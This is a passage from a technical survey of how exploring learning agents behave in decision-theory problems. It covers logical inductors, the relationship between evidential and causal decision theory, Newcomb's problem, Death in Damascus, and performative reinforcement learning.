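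An extra assumption, called good feedback, closes the gap. It requires a sequence of days f(1), f(2), f(3), … within the set, such that the result for day f(n) is always known by day f(n + 1). A program must also be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues' result on widely spaced days relies on this assumption.

The assumption suffices because the spaced-out days form an efficiently computable set B. Density-zero exploration counts the days in B separately, so the agent explores on the k-th one with probability at least p(B)/k, however far apart they are. A trader can then settle each bet before making the next and still collect an unlimited amount if exploration stops. The agent must therefore explore infinitely often on B, and therefore also on the larger set that contains B. The assumption is fairly mild, since f can grow extremely fast.

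### Rare actions and magnified errors

Exploring more rarely has another cost for an agent that relies on conditional expectations. Such an agent in effect divides one estimate by another:

E[U | A = a] = E[U · 1ₐ] / P(A = a)

where 1ₐ is 1 if the agent takes action a and 0 if it does not. If the action has probability p, an error of size e in the numerator becomes an error of e/p in the result.

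If the agent takes the $10 with probability 0.001, an error of 0.0006 in the numerator can lower the $10's conditional expectation from 1 to 0.4, below the $5's value of 0.5. If the agent took the $10 half the time, the same error would lower the expectation only to 0.9988.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) contains a general version of this result. It deals with estimation algorithms whose mean squared error no other efficient algorithm can beat by more than a small margin e. Suppose another efficient algorithm did better by a margin m in some recognisable type of case that comes up with probability p. A hybrid that used this algorithm in those cases and the original everywhere else would beat the original by p · m overall, so p · m can be at most e. The original is therefore only guaranteed to be within e/p of the best in those cases. With e = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, that margin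 is 0.1.

*Musings on Exploration* applies this result to exploring agents. If an agent's exploration fades, its other errors must therefore shrink faster than its exploration rate, or its estimates for the unfavoured action will not improve. Fading exploration is less of a problem for a bandit learner, which keeps a separate average for each arm and never divides by a probability. Exploring less only leaves it with fewer data. If it explores a hundredth as often, the typical random error in a neglected arm's average is ten times as large, because that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries.

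### Convergence and speed

Most of these guarantees describe what happens in the limit, and convergence can be very slow. The rates researchers have proved for Q-learning are discouraging. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) bounds the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy when the learner mixes uniformly random actions, at a constant rate ε, with a softened form of greedy choice. For high accuracy, halving ε multiplies the bound by 2^(4r + 2), where r steps are enough to get from any situation to any other. That is a factor of 64 when r = 1 and more than 16,000 when r = 3.

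The dependence on r arises because long runs of specific exploratory actions are rare. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent explores and picks a particular action with probability 0.05 at each step, so five specific exploratory actions in a row have a probability of about 3 in 10 million. More exploration speeds up learning but lowers performance. In Nanda and Chen's analysis, the part of the final shortfall that comes from random actions is at most proportional to ε.

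Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, proved the first regret bound for classical Q-learning, without optimism or exploration bonuses, in an endless discounted problem. They first analysed Boltzmann exploration, in which the learner picks higher-rated actions more often and becomes greedier over time. Its regret can be close to linear when the best action is only slightly better than the alternatives. Combining it with fading ε-exploration gave a bound of roughly N^(9/10) over N steps, however small the best action's advantage. The bound on average loss per step then shrinks like N^(−1/10), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many steps. Real learners may do much better than these upper bounds.

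Logical inductors have no comparable rates, and density-zero exploration adds a further delay. Suppose the important decisions fall on a sparse set of days to which p gives a weight of one in a million. Over the first K of those days, the set's own term in p produces about (log K)/1,000,000 explorations in expectation. That expected number reaches 1 only when K is about e^1,000,000, which has more than 434,000 digits.

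## Does exploration make an evidential agent choose like a causal one?

An agent's exploratory actions may be its only evidence about the actions it does not favour, however rarely it explores. If an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) has only ever taken an action at random, its experience of that action measures the action's causal effects, which causal decision theory (CDT) uses to choose. In many problems, the exploring agent therefore ends up choosing as CDT recommends. This depends on the agent knowing its own habits, and on nothing in the environment predicting or sharing its random choices.

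### A randomised trial

People with bad headaches are more likely to take painkillers, so those who take them may report more pain than those who don't, even if the pills work. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the pill. The two groups then start with equally bad headaches on average, and the difference in pain afterwards is the effect of the pill.

An exploring agent runs the same kind of trial on itself. Let X be the event that the exploration step chose the action, and let H stand for everything the action does not cause, such as the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the random choice is independent of H, and the payoff does not depend on why the agent acted. Then

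E[U | A = a, X] = Σ P(H = h) · E[U | A = a, H = h] = E[U | do(a)], summed over the possible values h

Judea Pearl's notation do(a) means setting the action to a from outside while leaving its causes unchanged. CDT picks the action with the highest E[U | do(a)]. EDT weights each h by P(H = h | A = a) instead of P(H = h), and randomisation makes these probabilities equal.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole dispute between EDT and CDT to the kind of independence each requires. Both theories calculate expected utility over possible states of the world that must be independent of the agent's actions, but EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT requires causal independence. The two requirements coincide for a properly randomised action, because it is correlated only with its own effects.

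### Two kinds of cases in one average

Most agents do not keep separate records of exploratory and deliberate actions. Their conditional expected utility is a weighted average of the two:

E[U | A = a] = w · E[U | A = a, X] + (1 − w) · E[U | A = a, not X]

where w = P(X | A = a) is the share of cases of action a that come from exploration. If the agent explores with probability ε, picks each of k actions equally often when it does, and otherwise takes action a with probability q, then

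w = (ε/k) / (ε/k + (1 − ε) · q)

With two actions and ε = 0.01, an action that the agent always favours has q = 1 and w of about 0.005, so deliberate cases get about 99.5% of the weight in its conditional expected utility. An action that the agent never favours has q = 0 and w = 1. Its conditional expected utility comes entirely from exploratory cases, so it equals the action's causal effect, however small ε is.

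Consider Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows the agent's usual choice but cannot tell when it will explore. These are the average payoffs:

| The agent's usual choice | When it takes only the closed box | When it takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent compares two payoffs in the same row, and in each row taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The usual evidential argument for taking only the closed box compares $1,000,000 in the top row with $1,000 in the bottom row. An agent with a settled habit cannot make that comparison, because a single exploratory action does not change the habit that the predictor responds to.

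### Garrabrant's example

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a version of this problem for the exploring agent built on a logical inductor. The agent again takes the five or the ten, but now it also receives 100 times the probability that its own inductor gave to its taking the five:

Uₙ = Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)

This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. Write p for Pₙ(Aₙ = 5). Traders in the market can read p, so the inductor learns that

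E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] = 5 + 100p and E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10] = 10 + 100p

The ten is ahead by 5 whatever p is. The prediction is worth far more than either bill, but it appears in both expectations and cancels out. With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are:

| Habit | p | Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly takes the five | 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| Mostly takes the ten | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

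Suppose the agent starts out mostly taking the five. On the rare days when it explores, it takes the ten and gets about 5 more than usual, because the inductor did not predict the exploration and still gave the five a high probability. The agent learns that the ten is better and switches. The inductor then learns to give the ten a high probability, and the large bonus disappears. Exploring the five cannot restore the bonus, since the five now pays even less than the ten. With a smaller ε, the agent's income would fall from nearly 105 to nearly 10.

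*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* discusses a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction for itself. Even with this weaker predictor, an agent that relies on exploration to make its conditional expectations well defined does not associate taking one box with a full box, so it takes both. The post proposes making the exploration predictable instead, although its author later found major flaws in the article.

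### Learning to defect

The same mechanism destroys cooperation. Garrabrant considers a prisoner's dilemma between an exploring agent and an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The opponent cooperates with probability c, which is its estimate of the chance that the agent will cooperate. The agent's expected payoffs are

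- 3c for cooperating
- 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c for defecting.

Defecting is better by 1 + c, which is always positive. If the agent starts by cooperating 99% of the time, it averages 4.96 when it defects to explore and 2.97 when it cooperates, so it learns to defect. The opponent notices and begins to defect too. The agent can see the opponent defecting more, but the opponent's behaviour on any given day is independent of what the agent does that day, so the agent has no reason to return to cooperating. Its average payoff falls from about 2.99 to about 1.03.

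EDT is supposed to cooperate here because the opponent's action mirrors the agent's. The opponent does follow the agent's habits over the long run, but it cannot match an exploratory defection that it did not expect, so the mirroring is absent from the exploratory data.

### Robots that do not know what they like

Demski used results like these to argue more generally that CDT and EDT are the same theory in the cases of most interest. The sequence of posts *CDT=EDT?* grew out of doubts in 2017 about whether decision theory needs causality at all. Demski found grounds to reject the usual arguments for CDT, but also found that EDT does not always do what people expect in Newcomb's problem.

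The smoking lesion problem is a common argument for CDT. In it, a lesion makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under CDT, people who enjoy smoking should smoke. Under EDT, it seems they should abstain, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The standard reply, the tickle defence, is that anyone who feels the urge to smoke already has this evidence, so smoking doesn't add to it.

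Demski constructed a version that blocks this reply. Half of a population of robots gain 10 utility from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-loving robot, whether or not it smokes, and each robot destroyed loses 100 utility. Each robot uses its utility function to calculate the value of its options, but the part that forms its beliefs can't access that function, so the robot can learn what it likes only from what it does.

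A causal smoke-lover smokes, since this adds 10 and does not affect the hunter. An evidential smoke-lover mostly doesn't, even with forced exploration. Suppose exploration makes every robot smoke 1% of the time. If the smoke-lovers also smoked whenever they could, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence of being on the list. But smoking would be no evidence if none of them chose to smoke, and then they would all prefer to. The population settles with smoke-lovers smoking about 1.5% of the time, because at that rate the evidence of being on the list lowers a smoker's expected value by exactly the 10 that smoking adds.

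At that point about 80% of all smoking is exploratory, and half of the robots doing it are smoke-lovers. The other 20% is deliberate, and only smoke-lovers do it. A robot that smokes therefore has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1), compared with about 50% for a robot that abstains. The extra 10 percentage points of destruction risk lower expected utility by 10, which cancels the value of smoking. Exploration brings the evidence close to the causal effect of smoking, but the small share of deliberate smoking leaves enough correlation to keep the robots from choosing as a causal agent would.

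A simple learner can have the same trouble in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it usually takes only the closed box and keeps one lifetime average for each action. The first time it explores by taking both boxes, it gets $1,001,000, so it switches to taking both. The predictor sees the new habit and leaves the closed box empty. The next payoff is therefore $1,000, which lowers the average for taking both boxes to $501,000, and the learner switches back. It now needs about 1,000 more exploratory payoffs of $1,001,000 before that average again exceeds $1,000,000 and it returns to taking both boxes. One more $1,000 payoff then makes it switch back again. This learner takes only the closed box more than 99% of the time. It does not behave like a causal agent even though it explores, because it pools data from periods in which it had different habits. A learner that started with the habit of taking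 both boxes would keep it.

### Adding self-knowledge

Garrabrant's agent avoids this pooling because its inductor knows the current value of p. Demski makes such self-knowledge an explicit condition. Let D be the agent's policy, here a probability for each action, and suppose that

1. the agent knows D when it evaluates its actions
2. every action has a probability of at least ε under D
3. nothing except D influences which action comes out
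4. apart from the minimum ε, D gives probability only to actions that are best by the agent's own calculation.

Under the third condition, an agent that knows D learns nothing more about the causes of D by seeing which action it takes. The action was just a random draw from probabilities it already knew:

P(H = h | A = a, D = d) = P(H = h | D = d)

The evidential and causal values of each action are then equal, so the same policies are acceptable under both theories. A smoke-loving robot that knew its policy was to smoke would already know that the hunter was coming. It would choose to smoke, because smoking would be worth −90 and abstaining −100.

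The fourth condition is a form of ratifiability, which requires each action an agent takes under a policy to be best given that the agent follows that policy. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to bring EDT into line with CDT in problems where they seemed to disagree, so it is unsurprising that it does so here. Demski adds the claim that capable agents would satisfy the condition without anyone imposing it, because they learn to predict themselves.

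Demski also compares an evidential logical-inductor agent, which uses E[U | A = a], with a causal one, which uses E[U | A = a, X] and so considers only exploratory cases. The two expectations are equal for an action that the agent takes only when exploring, and they can differ for a favoured action only if its results depend on whether the agent takes it deliberately or as exploration. Demski proves that the two agents converge to the same behaviour when each action has its own fixed payoff, but calls this theorem boring. The wider claim, which covers payoffs that also depend on the inductor's predictions, is only a conjecture.

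### How much the assumptions carry

The self-knowledge condition is reasonable for a logical inductor in the long run, but much less so for people or simple learners. Even when the condition holds, several policies may be ratifiable in the same problem. The theorem does not determine which one an agent will adopt, so an evidential and a causal agent could still adopt different ones.

The theorem also doesn't settle how to value a random policy. Demski's agent evaluates each action separately, and its probabilities must be consistent with those values. If the agent instead compared whole probability distributions by their expected utility, the two theories could disagree again, because a causal agent would ignore the evidence its choice of distribution provides. Philosophers dispute how CDT should treat such mixed decisions. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that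 a well-known defense of CDT by Arntzenius and Wallace, which appeals to mixed decisions, gets expected utilities wrong in many cases. Plommer tentatively prefers a proposal by Joyce.

The argument depends most on the third condition, which is that the agent's random choices are free of outside influence and that nothing else shares their source. Demski admits that this takes a great deal of trust in a random number generator. One can reply that an agent learns about causes by experimenting, so if its experiments are not independent, a causal agent will learn the wrong causal model and make the same mistakes as the evidential one. In that case the two agents still agree, but we can no longer claim that they choose as CDT recommends.

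### When a predictor foresees the exploration

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees exploratory choices as well as deliberate ones, exploring by taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000, and exploring by taking both boxes yields $1,000. The evidential agent therefore learns to take only the closed box, as EDT traditionally recommends. Demski's causal agent learns to do the same, because the $1,000,000 is there whenever it takes only the closed box in its experiments.

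Exploration makes an evidential agent choose like a causal one only when the predictor can foresee almost none of it. Suppose a forecaster replaces the inductor's probability in Garrabrant's example. It foresees a share r of the agent's exploratory choices and otherwise predicts the agent's usual choice. While the agent usually takes the five, an exploratory ten pays about 110 − 100r, compared with 105 for the five, so the ten looks better only if r is below 5%. In the standard Newcomb's problem, where the closed box holds 1,000 times as much as the open one, the threshold is 0.1%.

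Demski proposes that an agent should treat anything that carries extra information about the agent's action as an effect of that action. A perfect predictor's forecast then counts as an effect even though it came first, so CDT also recommends taking one box. This restores the equivalence by changing what counts as a cause in CDT. Most philosophers who recommend taking both boxes mean physical causes, and they would say that the experiment has misled the agent.

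The experiment is more clearly misleading in a problem called XOR blackmail. Each round there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2. A researcher can predict both the disaster and whether the agent will pay. If the disaster has happened or the agent will pay, but not both, the researcher sends a letter demanding a payment of 1. Paying doesn't prevent the disaster, so CDT recommends refusing.

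An agent that learns from exploration finds that when it receives the letter and randomly pays, there has been no disaster and it loses 1. When it receives the letter and randomly refuses, there has been a disaster and it loses 2. So it learns to pay. But an agent that always pays gets the letter in every round without a disaster and loses 1.01 per round on average, while one that always refuses gets the letter only after disasters and loses 0.02. Here exploration makes Demski's causal agent choose like an evidential one and lose about fifty times as much as it would by always refusing.

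Demski later noticed that the threshold rule, under which an agent takes any action it considers very unlikely, can prevent this when disasters are rarer than exploration. The agent then refuses, but only because the rule stops it from doing what it is nearly certain it will do. XOR blackmail also made Demski much less optimistic about the general argument. The problem seems to involve a real difference between causing a disaster and merely indicating one, and an agent that learns only from experiments of this kind cannot discover that difference.

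### Copies with the same random seed

Computers usually produce random choices from a starting number called a seed. Two copies of a program with the same seed and the same inputs explore at the same times and in the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma between such copies, when one defects to explore, the other always does too, and each gets a payoff of 1. Each gets 3 when they cooperate, so they keep cooperating. With different seeds, an agent that defects to explore usually does so while the other cooperates, and gets 5, so both agents learn to defect.

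Now suppose that a share r of one agent's exploratory actions are matched by the other. With the payoffs used above, and with exploration rare:

- While both usually cooperate, an exploratory defection pays 5 − 4r on average, which is less than 3 only if r is above 1/2.
- While both usually defect, an exploratory act of cooperation pays 3r, which is more than 1 only if r is above 1/3.

The agents therefore keep cooperating if the correlation is strong and keep defecting if it is weak. If it is between 1/3 and 1/2, they prefer whichever action they don't usually take, so neither habit lasts.

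Correlated experiments can also arise without a shared seed. Suppose two identical sellers compete for the same customers and set their prices with the same UCB algorithm, each treating its own prices as arms and ignoring the other seller. UCB makes no random choices, so if profits contain no noise and both sellers start from the same state, they try the same price in every round. Each seller then learns only what a price earns when both charge it, and both come to favour the price that is best for the pair. Noisy profits would give the sellers different records, which could lead them to try different prices.

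The reason is the same as for the copies. A seller that raises its price alone loses customers to its rival, but two sellers that raise their prices together both earn more. Because these sellers always experiment together, each algorithm records that high prices are profitable, which is true only when both sellers raise their prices. The algorithms cooperate as evidential agents might, though neither represents the other.

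### Learners that compare whole policies

An agent can avoid comparing actions within a single row by trying out habits instead. In Garrabrant's example, it could mostly take the five for a long period, then mostly take the ten for an equally long period, and compare its average income. It would average about 104 with the first habit and 11 with the second, so it would adopt the first. The agent still explores, but each trial now lasts long enough for the predictor to respond.

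Comparisons of this kind arise under natural selection. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) model a population of predictors and a population of players, whose members meet at random. Predictors can observe a player's type and so predict the player's choice. Some players take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, and take one box. Others ignore it and take both. Evolution favours the first type because its members find the closed box full. They also give a causal analysis to show that this needs no strange assumptions about causes. A player's type causes both the prediction and the choice, so a causal theorist who could choose a type in advance would choose the one-boxing type.

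The right comparison can also depend on which past cases a learner treats as similar. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers a learner that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and takes whichever action was followed by high rewards in similar past problems. This procedure, often called the law of effect, amounts to EDT, since the average reward that followed an action estimates E[U | A = a].

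This result is compatible with Garrabrant's because the learner uses an evidential rule in both cases but has different data. If the data include long periods of habitually taking one box and long periods of habitually taking both, and the predictor adjusted to each habit, then taking one box was usually followed by $1,000,000 and the learner takes one box. If the data for the less favoured action come only from unpredicted exploration within one habit, the same rule leads it to take both. Most ordinary value learners fall between these two cases, and the policies they can settle on depend on how the environment responds to them.

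The agent's choice also depends on how its reward is determined. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of some utility function. The agent's own decision theory determines its choice if the overseer sees the outcome itself, such as the money in the boxes, but the overseer's decision theory determines it if the overseer sees only the agent's action and has to estimate the outcome.

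Oesterheld leaves learning aside, but the second case implies a limit on what exploration can do. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the overseer never sees the money. An overseer that uses ordinary conditional expectations awards 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. If it cannot tell exploratory actions from deliberate ones, it scores them the same way. No amount of random exploration will then make the agent choose causally, because the agent learns the overseer's estimates rather than what the boxes contain.

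### Success or distortion

A causal decision theorist can argue that exploration corrects a mistake in EDT by removing a correlation that Garrabrant's agent could never have used. The inductor's probability is already fixed when the agent acts each day, and given that probability, choosing the ten pays 5 more. The agent learned this from a fair experiment. On this view, its low income does not show that it chose badly, because no single choice could have produced the bonus.

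Others object that the agent learns from the wrong cases. By taking a ten to explore, it learns what happens when an agent known for taking fives unexpectedly takes a ten, but it then uses that result to decide whether to take tens in general. Once it acts on its finding, the conditions that made the ten profitable disappear. An agent that could foresee this and rewrite its own code would prefer to become one that takes the five. In a related problem with a stronger predictor, Garrabrant regards a similar wish to commit in advance as a bad sign for any decision theory.

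The objection seems stronger when the aim is to build an agent than when it is to define rational choice. Designers added exploration to correct false beliefs about untaken actions, and it does correct them, since the agent's estimate of an exploratory ten is accurate. But exploration also decides between two theories of choice, which the designers may not have intended, and in Garrabrant's example this side effect costs the agent about 90% of its income. Demski accepts that an agent with good self-knowledge will take both boxes and defect when its predictors are imperfect. On that view, the agent can't get the larger reward by comparing single actions better. It has to do something else, such as choose a policy before seeing the situation, bargain with the other player, or explore in a way that others can predict.

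## What do value learners settle on when the environment responds to their policy?

A value learner, such as a Q-learner, works well when rewards depend only on the situation and the action, but it can fail when other people or programs adjust to its habits. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) is the main mathematical treatment of value learners in such environments.

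The motivating example is a self-driving car that has to arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. The data will probably favour careful driving, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer trips. But once many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars yield and start cutting them off. Trips then take much longer than careful trips did in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Human drivers have already taken advantage of cautious self-driving cars in this way.

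### Newcomb's problem for a learner

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current situation and action determine the probabilities of the next situation and the reward. In Bell and colleagues' generalisation, a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities also depend on the policy π:

- the next situation s′ is drawn from T(s, a, π)
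- the reward is drawn from R(s, a, s′, π).

The environment responds to the agent's probabilities, not to the action the agent happens to draw, so drawing an exploratory action doesn't change that response. T and R are defined even for actions that π never takes, so an untaken action has a true value under the current policy, q_π(a | s), even if the learner has no data on it.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single situation. If the agent takes only the closed box ("one-boxes") with probability p, the predictor fills that box with 10 with probability p. The open box always holds 5. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average and taking both boxes ("two-boxing") pays 5 + 10p, so the policy as a whole earns

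p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

As before, two-boxing has a higher payoff than one-boxing in every row, here by 5. The best policy is still to always one-box, because the payoffs of both actions fall as the agent two-boxes more often.

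### Strong and weak ratifiability

A policy π is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest q_π, which is the ratifiability condition from the previous section. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every situation the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions:

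- The learner is greedy in the limit, as in the GLIE condition for Q-learning.
- If the policy converges, the learner's estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the limiting policy kept taking an action that was worse than some alternative. The estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and a learner that is greedy in the limit would then stop taking the worse action. The policy would therefore not have converged.

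Q-learning and SARSA meet the condition on estimates if they store their values in a table, explore infinitely often, use suitable step sizes and face a continuous environment. In a continuous environment, a small change in the policy changes the transitions and rewards only slightly. This assumption is realistic when others estimate the agent's habits from a sample of its behaviour. The theorem also covers neural networks if their estimates become accurate in the same sense.

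Without endless exploration, the estimates need to be accurate only for actions that the learner takes infinitely often. The limiting policy then needs only to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes have equal value. This condition doesn't restrict the value of untaken actions, so any policy that always takes the same action qualifies, including one-boxing.

For example, suppose a greedy learner first adopts a policy of always one-boxing and gets 10, then a policy of always two-boxing and gets 5. It returns to one-boxing and stays there. Its estimate of 5 for two-boxing is now too low, because the predictor expects it to one-box and two-boxing would yield 15. This is ordinary lock-in, but here it keeps the learner on the best policy. If the learner keeps exploring, it discovers that two-boxing can yield 15, and its policy can no longer converge to one-boxing.

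Lock-in protects bad policies just as well, since always two-boxing is weakly ratifiable too. In some problems the best policy is not even weakly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where p is the probability of the first:

- the first action pays 1 − 100(p − ½)²
- the second pays −100(p − ½)².

The best policy takes the first action with probability p = 0.505 and has an expected reward of about 0.50. But the first action always gives 1 more reward than the second, so a learner that explores forever can converge only to taking the first action every time, which gives a reward of −24.

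There can also be several strongly ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays a coordination game with an opponent who draws its action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable. The theorem doesn't determine which of these a learner will reach, if any.

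### Death in Damascus

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues show this with Death in Damascus, a problem introduced by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1976. Death will come for the agent tomorrow, and the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where it predicts the agent will be. In the learning version, the reward is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does. An agent that stays with probability p survives with probability 2p(1 − p). The best policy, which is also the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, for an average reward of 5.

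A learner that uses ε-exploration always gives one action a probability of 1 − ε, so with fading exploration it can't converge to choosing each city half the time. The theorem therefore implies that the learner can't converge to any policy if it explores infinitely often.

Softmax learners, which use Boltzmann exploration, can mix actions more evenly. They choose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/β), where β is a temperature that falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested them on an asymmetric version in which dying in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only strongly ratifiable one, flees with probability 2/3 and has an expected reward of about 6.67.

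The temperature in round n was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. The researchers counted a trial as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, since a learner that always fled would value it at 5. They ran 20,000 trials with α at each multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 at each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success curve bent sharply. Learners that cooled slowly enough converged reliably.

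Lock-in probably explains many of the failures with fast cooling. Suppose a learner rates Damascus 1 point below Aleppo. With α = 0.1, it still tries Damascus about 9% of the time in round 5,000. With α = 0.5, it almost never does, so a few early deaths in Damascus can make it avoid that city permanently.

### Learners that never settle

Slow cooling is not always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, in which the only strongly ratifiable policy takes each of three actions a third of the time. Near that policy, the expected reward of an action is roughly

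5 × (its own probability) + (the probability of the next action in a cycle)

An action that the learner takes slightly too often therefore looks better than the others, and the learner takes it even more. The first term disappears once any action's probability falls to 1/4. After that, each action earns reward according to how often the learner takes the next one, which gives the learner a reason to move around the cycle.

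A learner in this problem provably fails to converge with probability 1 if it explores infinitely often, uses the same step size for every action, and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences in value. Softmax learners with a temperature that falls to zero have this last property.

The failure may also occur in simpler games. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only strongly ratifiable policy is again an even mixture. If the agent plays rock a little too often, paper becomes slightly better but scissors becomes much worse, so the agent drops scissors and moves further from the even mixture.

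Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners whose temperature falls slowly never converge in this game. They have no proof, and their evidence is five runs with a temperature of 1/log t, in which the probability of playing rock did not settle.

Converging to the even mixture would be bad for the agent here, because that policy loses as often as it wins and earns −3 per round. Always making the same move leads only to draws and earns 0. A learner with ε = 0.01 that keeps switching its favourite move averages about −0.09, because it usually draws. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, by contrast, the even mixture is the best policy, and some value learners find it.

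### How often the learner takes each action

Even if a learner's policy keeps changing, the share of rounds in which it takes each action might converge. Bell and colleagues prove three results about these long-run frequencies, for problems with one situation and learners whose exploration fades until they almost always take their favourite action:

1. All actions with a positive long-run frequency must pay the same when the agent takes them all the time.
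2. If there is more than one such action, then each must have an alternative that pays at least as much while the agent mostly takes that action. Otherwise, the learner would have no reason to switch.
3. Suppose the learner explores an action infinitely often, mostly while it is committed to one of its frequent actions, but the action's long-run frequency is zero. Then the action either pays no more than at least one of the frequent actions while the agent mostly takes that one, or pays less than they do when the agent takes it all the time.

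In the original Death in Damascus, these results imply that if the frequencies of visiting the two cities converge, both must be positive. A learner could therefore visit each city half the time, as the best policy does, and still die almost every day, because on any given day it strongly favours one city and Death can predict which. Its average payoff would then tend to 0, compared with 5 for the best policy.

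In the asymmetric version, always staying yields 0 and always fleeing yields 5, so the two actions can't both have positive frequency. The third result also rules out staying nearly all the time. If the frequencies converge, the learner flees nearly every day and gets about 5, less than the 6.67 it would get by mixing.

In Newcomb's problem, the frequency of one-boxing can converge to 100% even though the policy can't converge to one-boxing. This can happen to the learner from the previous section that kept one lifetime average per action and switched back and forth. With the payoffs used here, exploratory two-boxing yields 15 and deliberate two-boxing yields 5, so the average for two-boxing stays near 10 if the two happen about equally often. Deliberate two-boxing then becomes rare along with exploratory two-boxing as exploration fades. Endless exploration therefore prevents the policy from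 settling on one-boxing, but the learner can still collect most of the reward.

Bell and colleagues also conjecture that for a learner with ε-exploration, even the frequencies fail to converge in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. They calculated the direction in which the frequencies would move from each starting point and found nothing that seemed to attract them. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the learners oscillated between moves. The oscillations grew longer, which makes sense because these learners used lifetime averages, which take longer to change as data accumulate.

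### Retraining after the environment responds

Later researchers have studied the same problem under the name performative reinforcement learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) defines a policy as performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, and as performatively optimal if no other policy earns more once the environment has responded. Stability corresponds closely to strong ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is performatively stable, while always one-boxing is performatively optimal.

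Mandal and colleagues analyse repeated retraining, in which the designer deploys a policy, waits for the environment to respond, finds the best policy for that environment as though it were fixed, and deploys the new one. They add a penalty of strength λ that discourages concentrated policies, and prove that retraining converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if λ is large enough compared with how strongly the environment responds. They prove a similar result for gradient ascent, under extra limits on how strongly the transitions respond.

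Death in Damascus shows what the penalty does. Without it, a designer who deploys "always stay" finds that fleeing is better, deploys "always flee", finds that staying is better, and so on forever. With a quadratic penalty like the one Mandal and colleagues use, each retraining changes the probability of staying from pₜ to

pₜ₊₁ = ½ − (10/λ) · (pₜ − ½)

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. If λ = 20, the distance from ½ halves each time and the policy converges to an even mixture. If λ is below 10, the distance grows and the policy ends up switching between the two cities.

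The penalty makes retraining converge but doesn't make the stable policy optimal. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier work pursued only stable policies, which can be worse than the optimal one by a fixed amount. Their algorithm compares pairs of slightly different policies, each in the environment it brings about, and moves towards the better one. In Newcomb's problem, it would compare one-boxing 50% of the time, which earns 7.5, with one-boxing 60% of the time, which earns 8. They prove that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for an objective that also rewards randomness. The proof requires that the environment responds smoothly to the policy, that the agent regularly visits every situation, and that the reward for randomness is strong compared with the environment's response.

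### Policy-gradient learners

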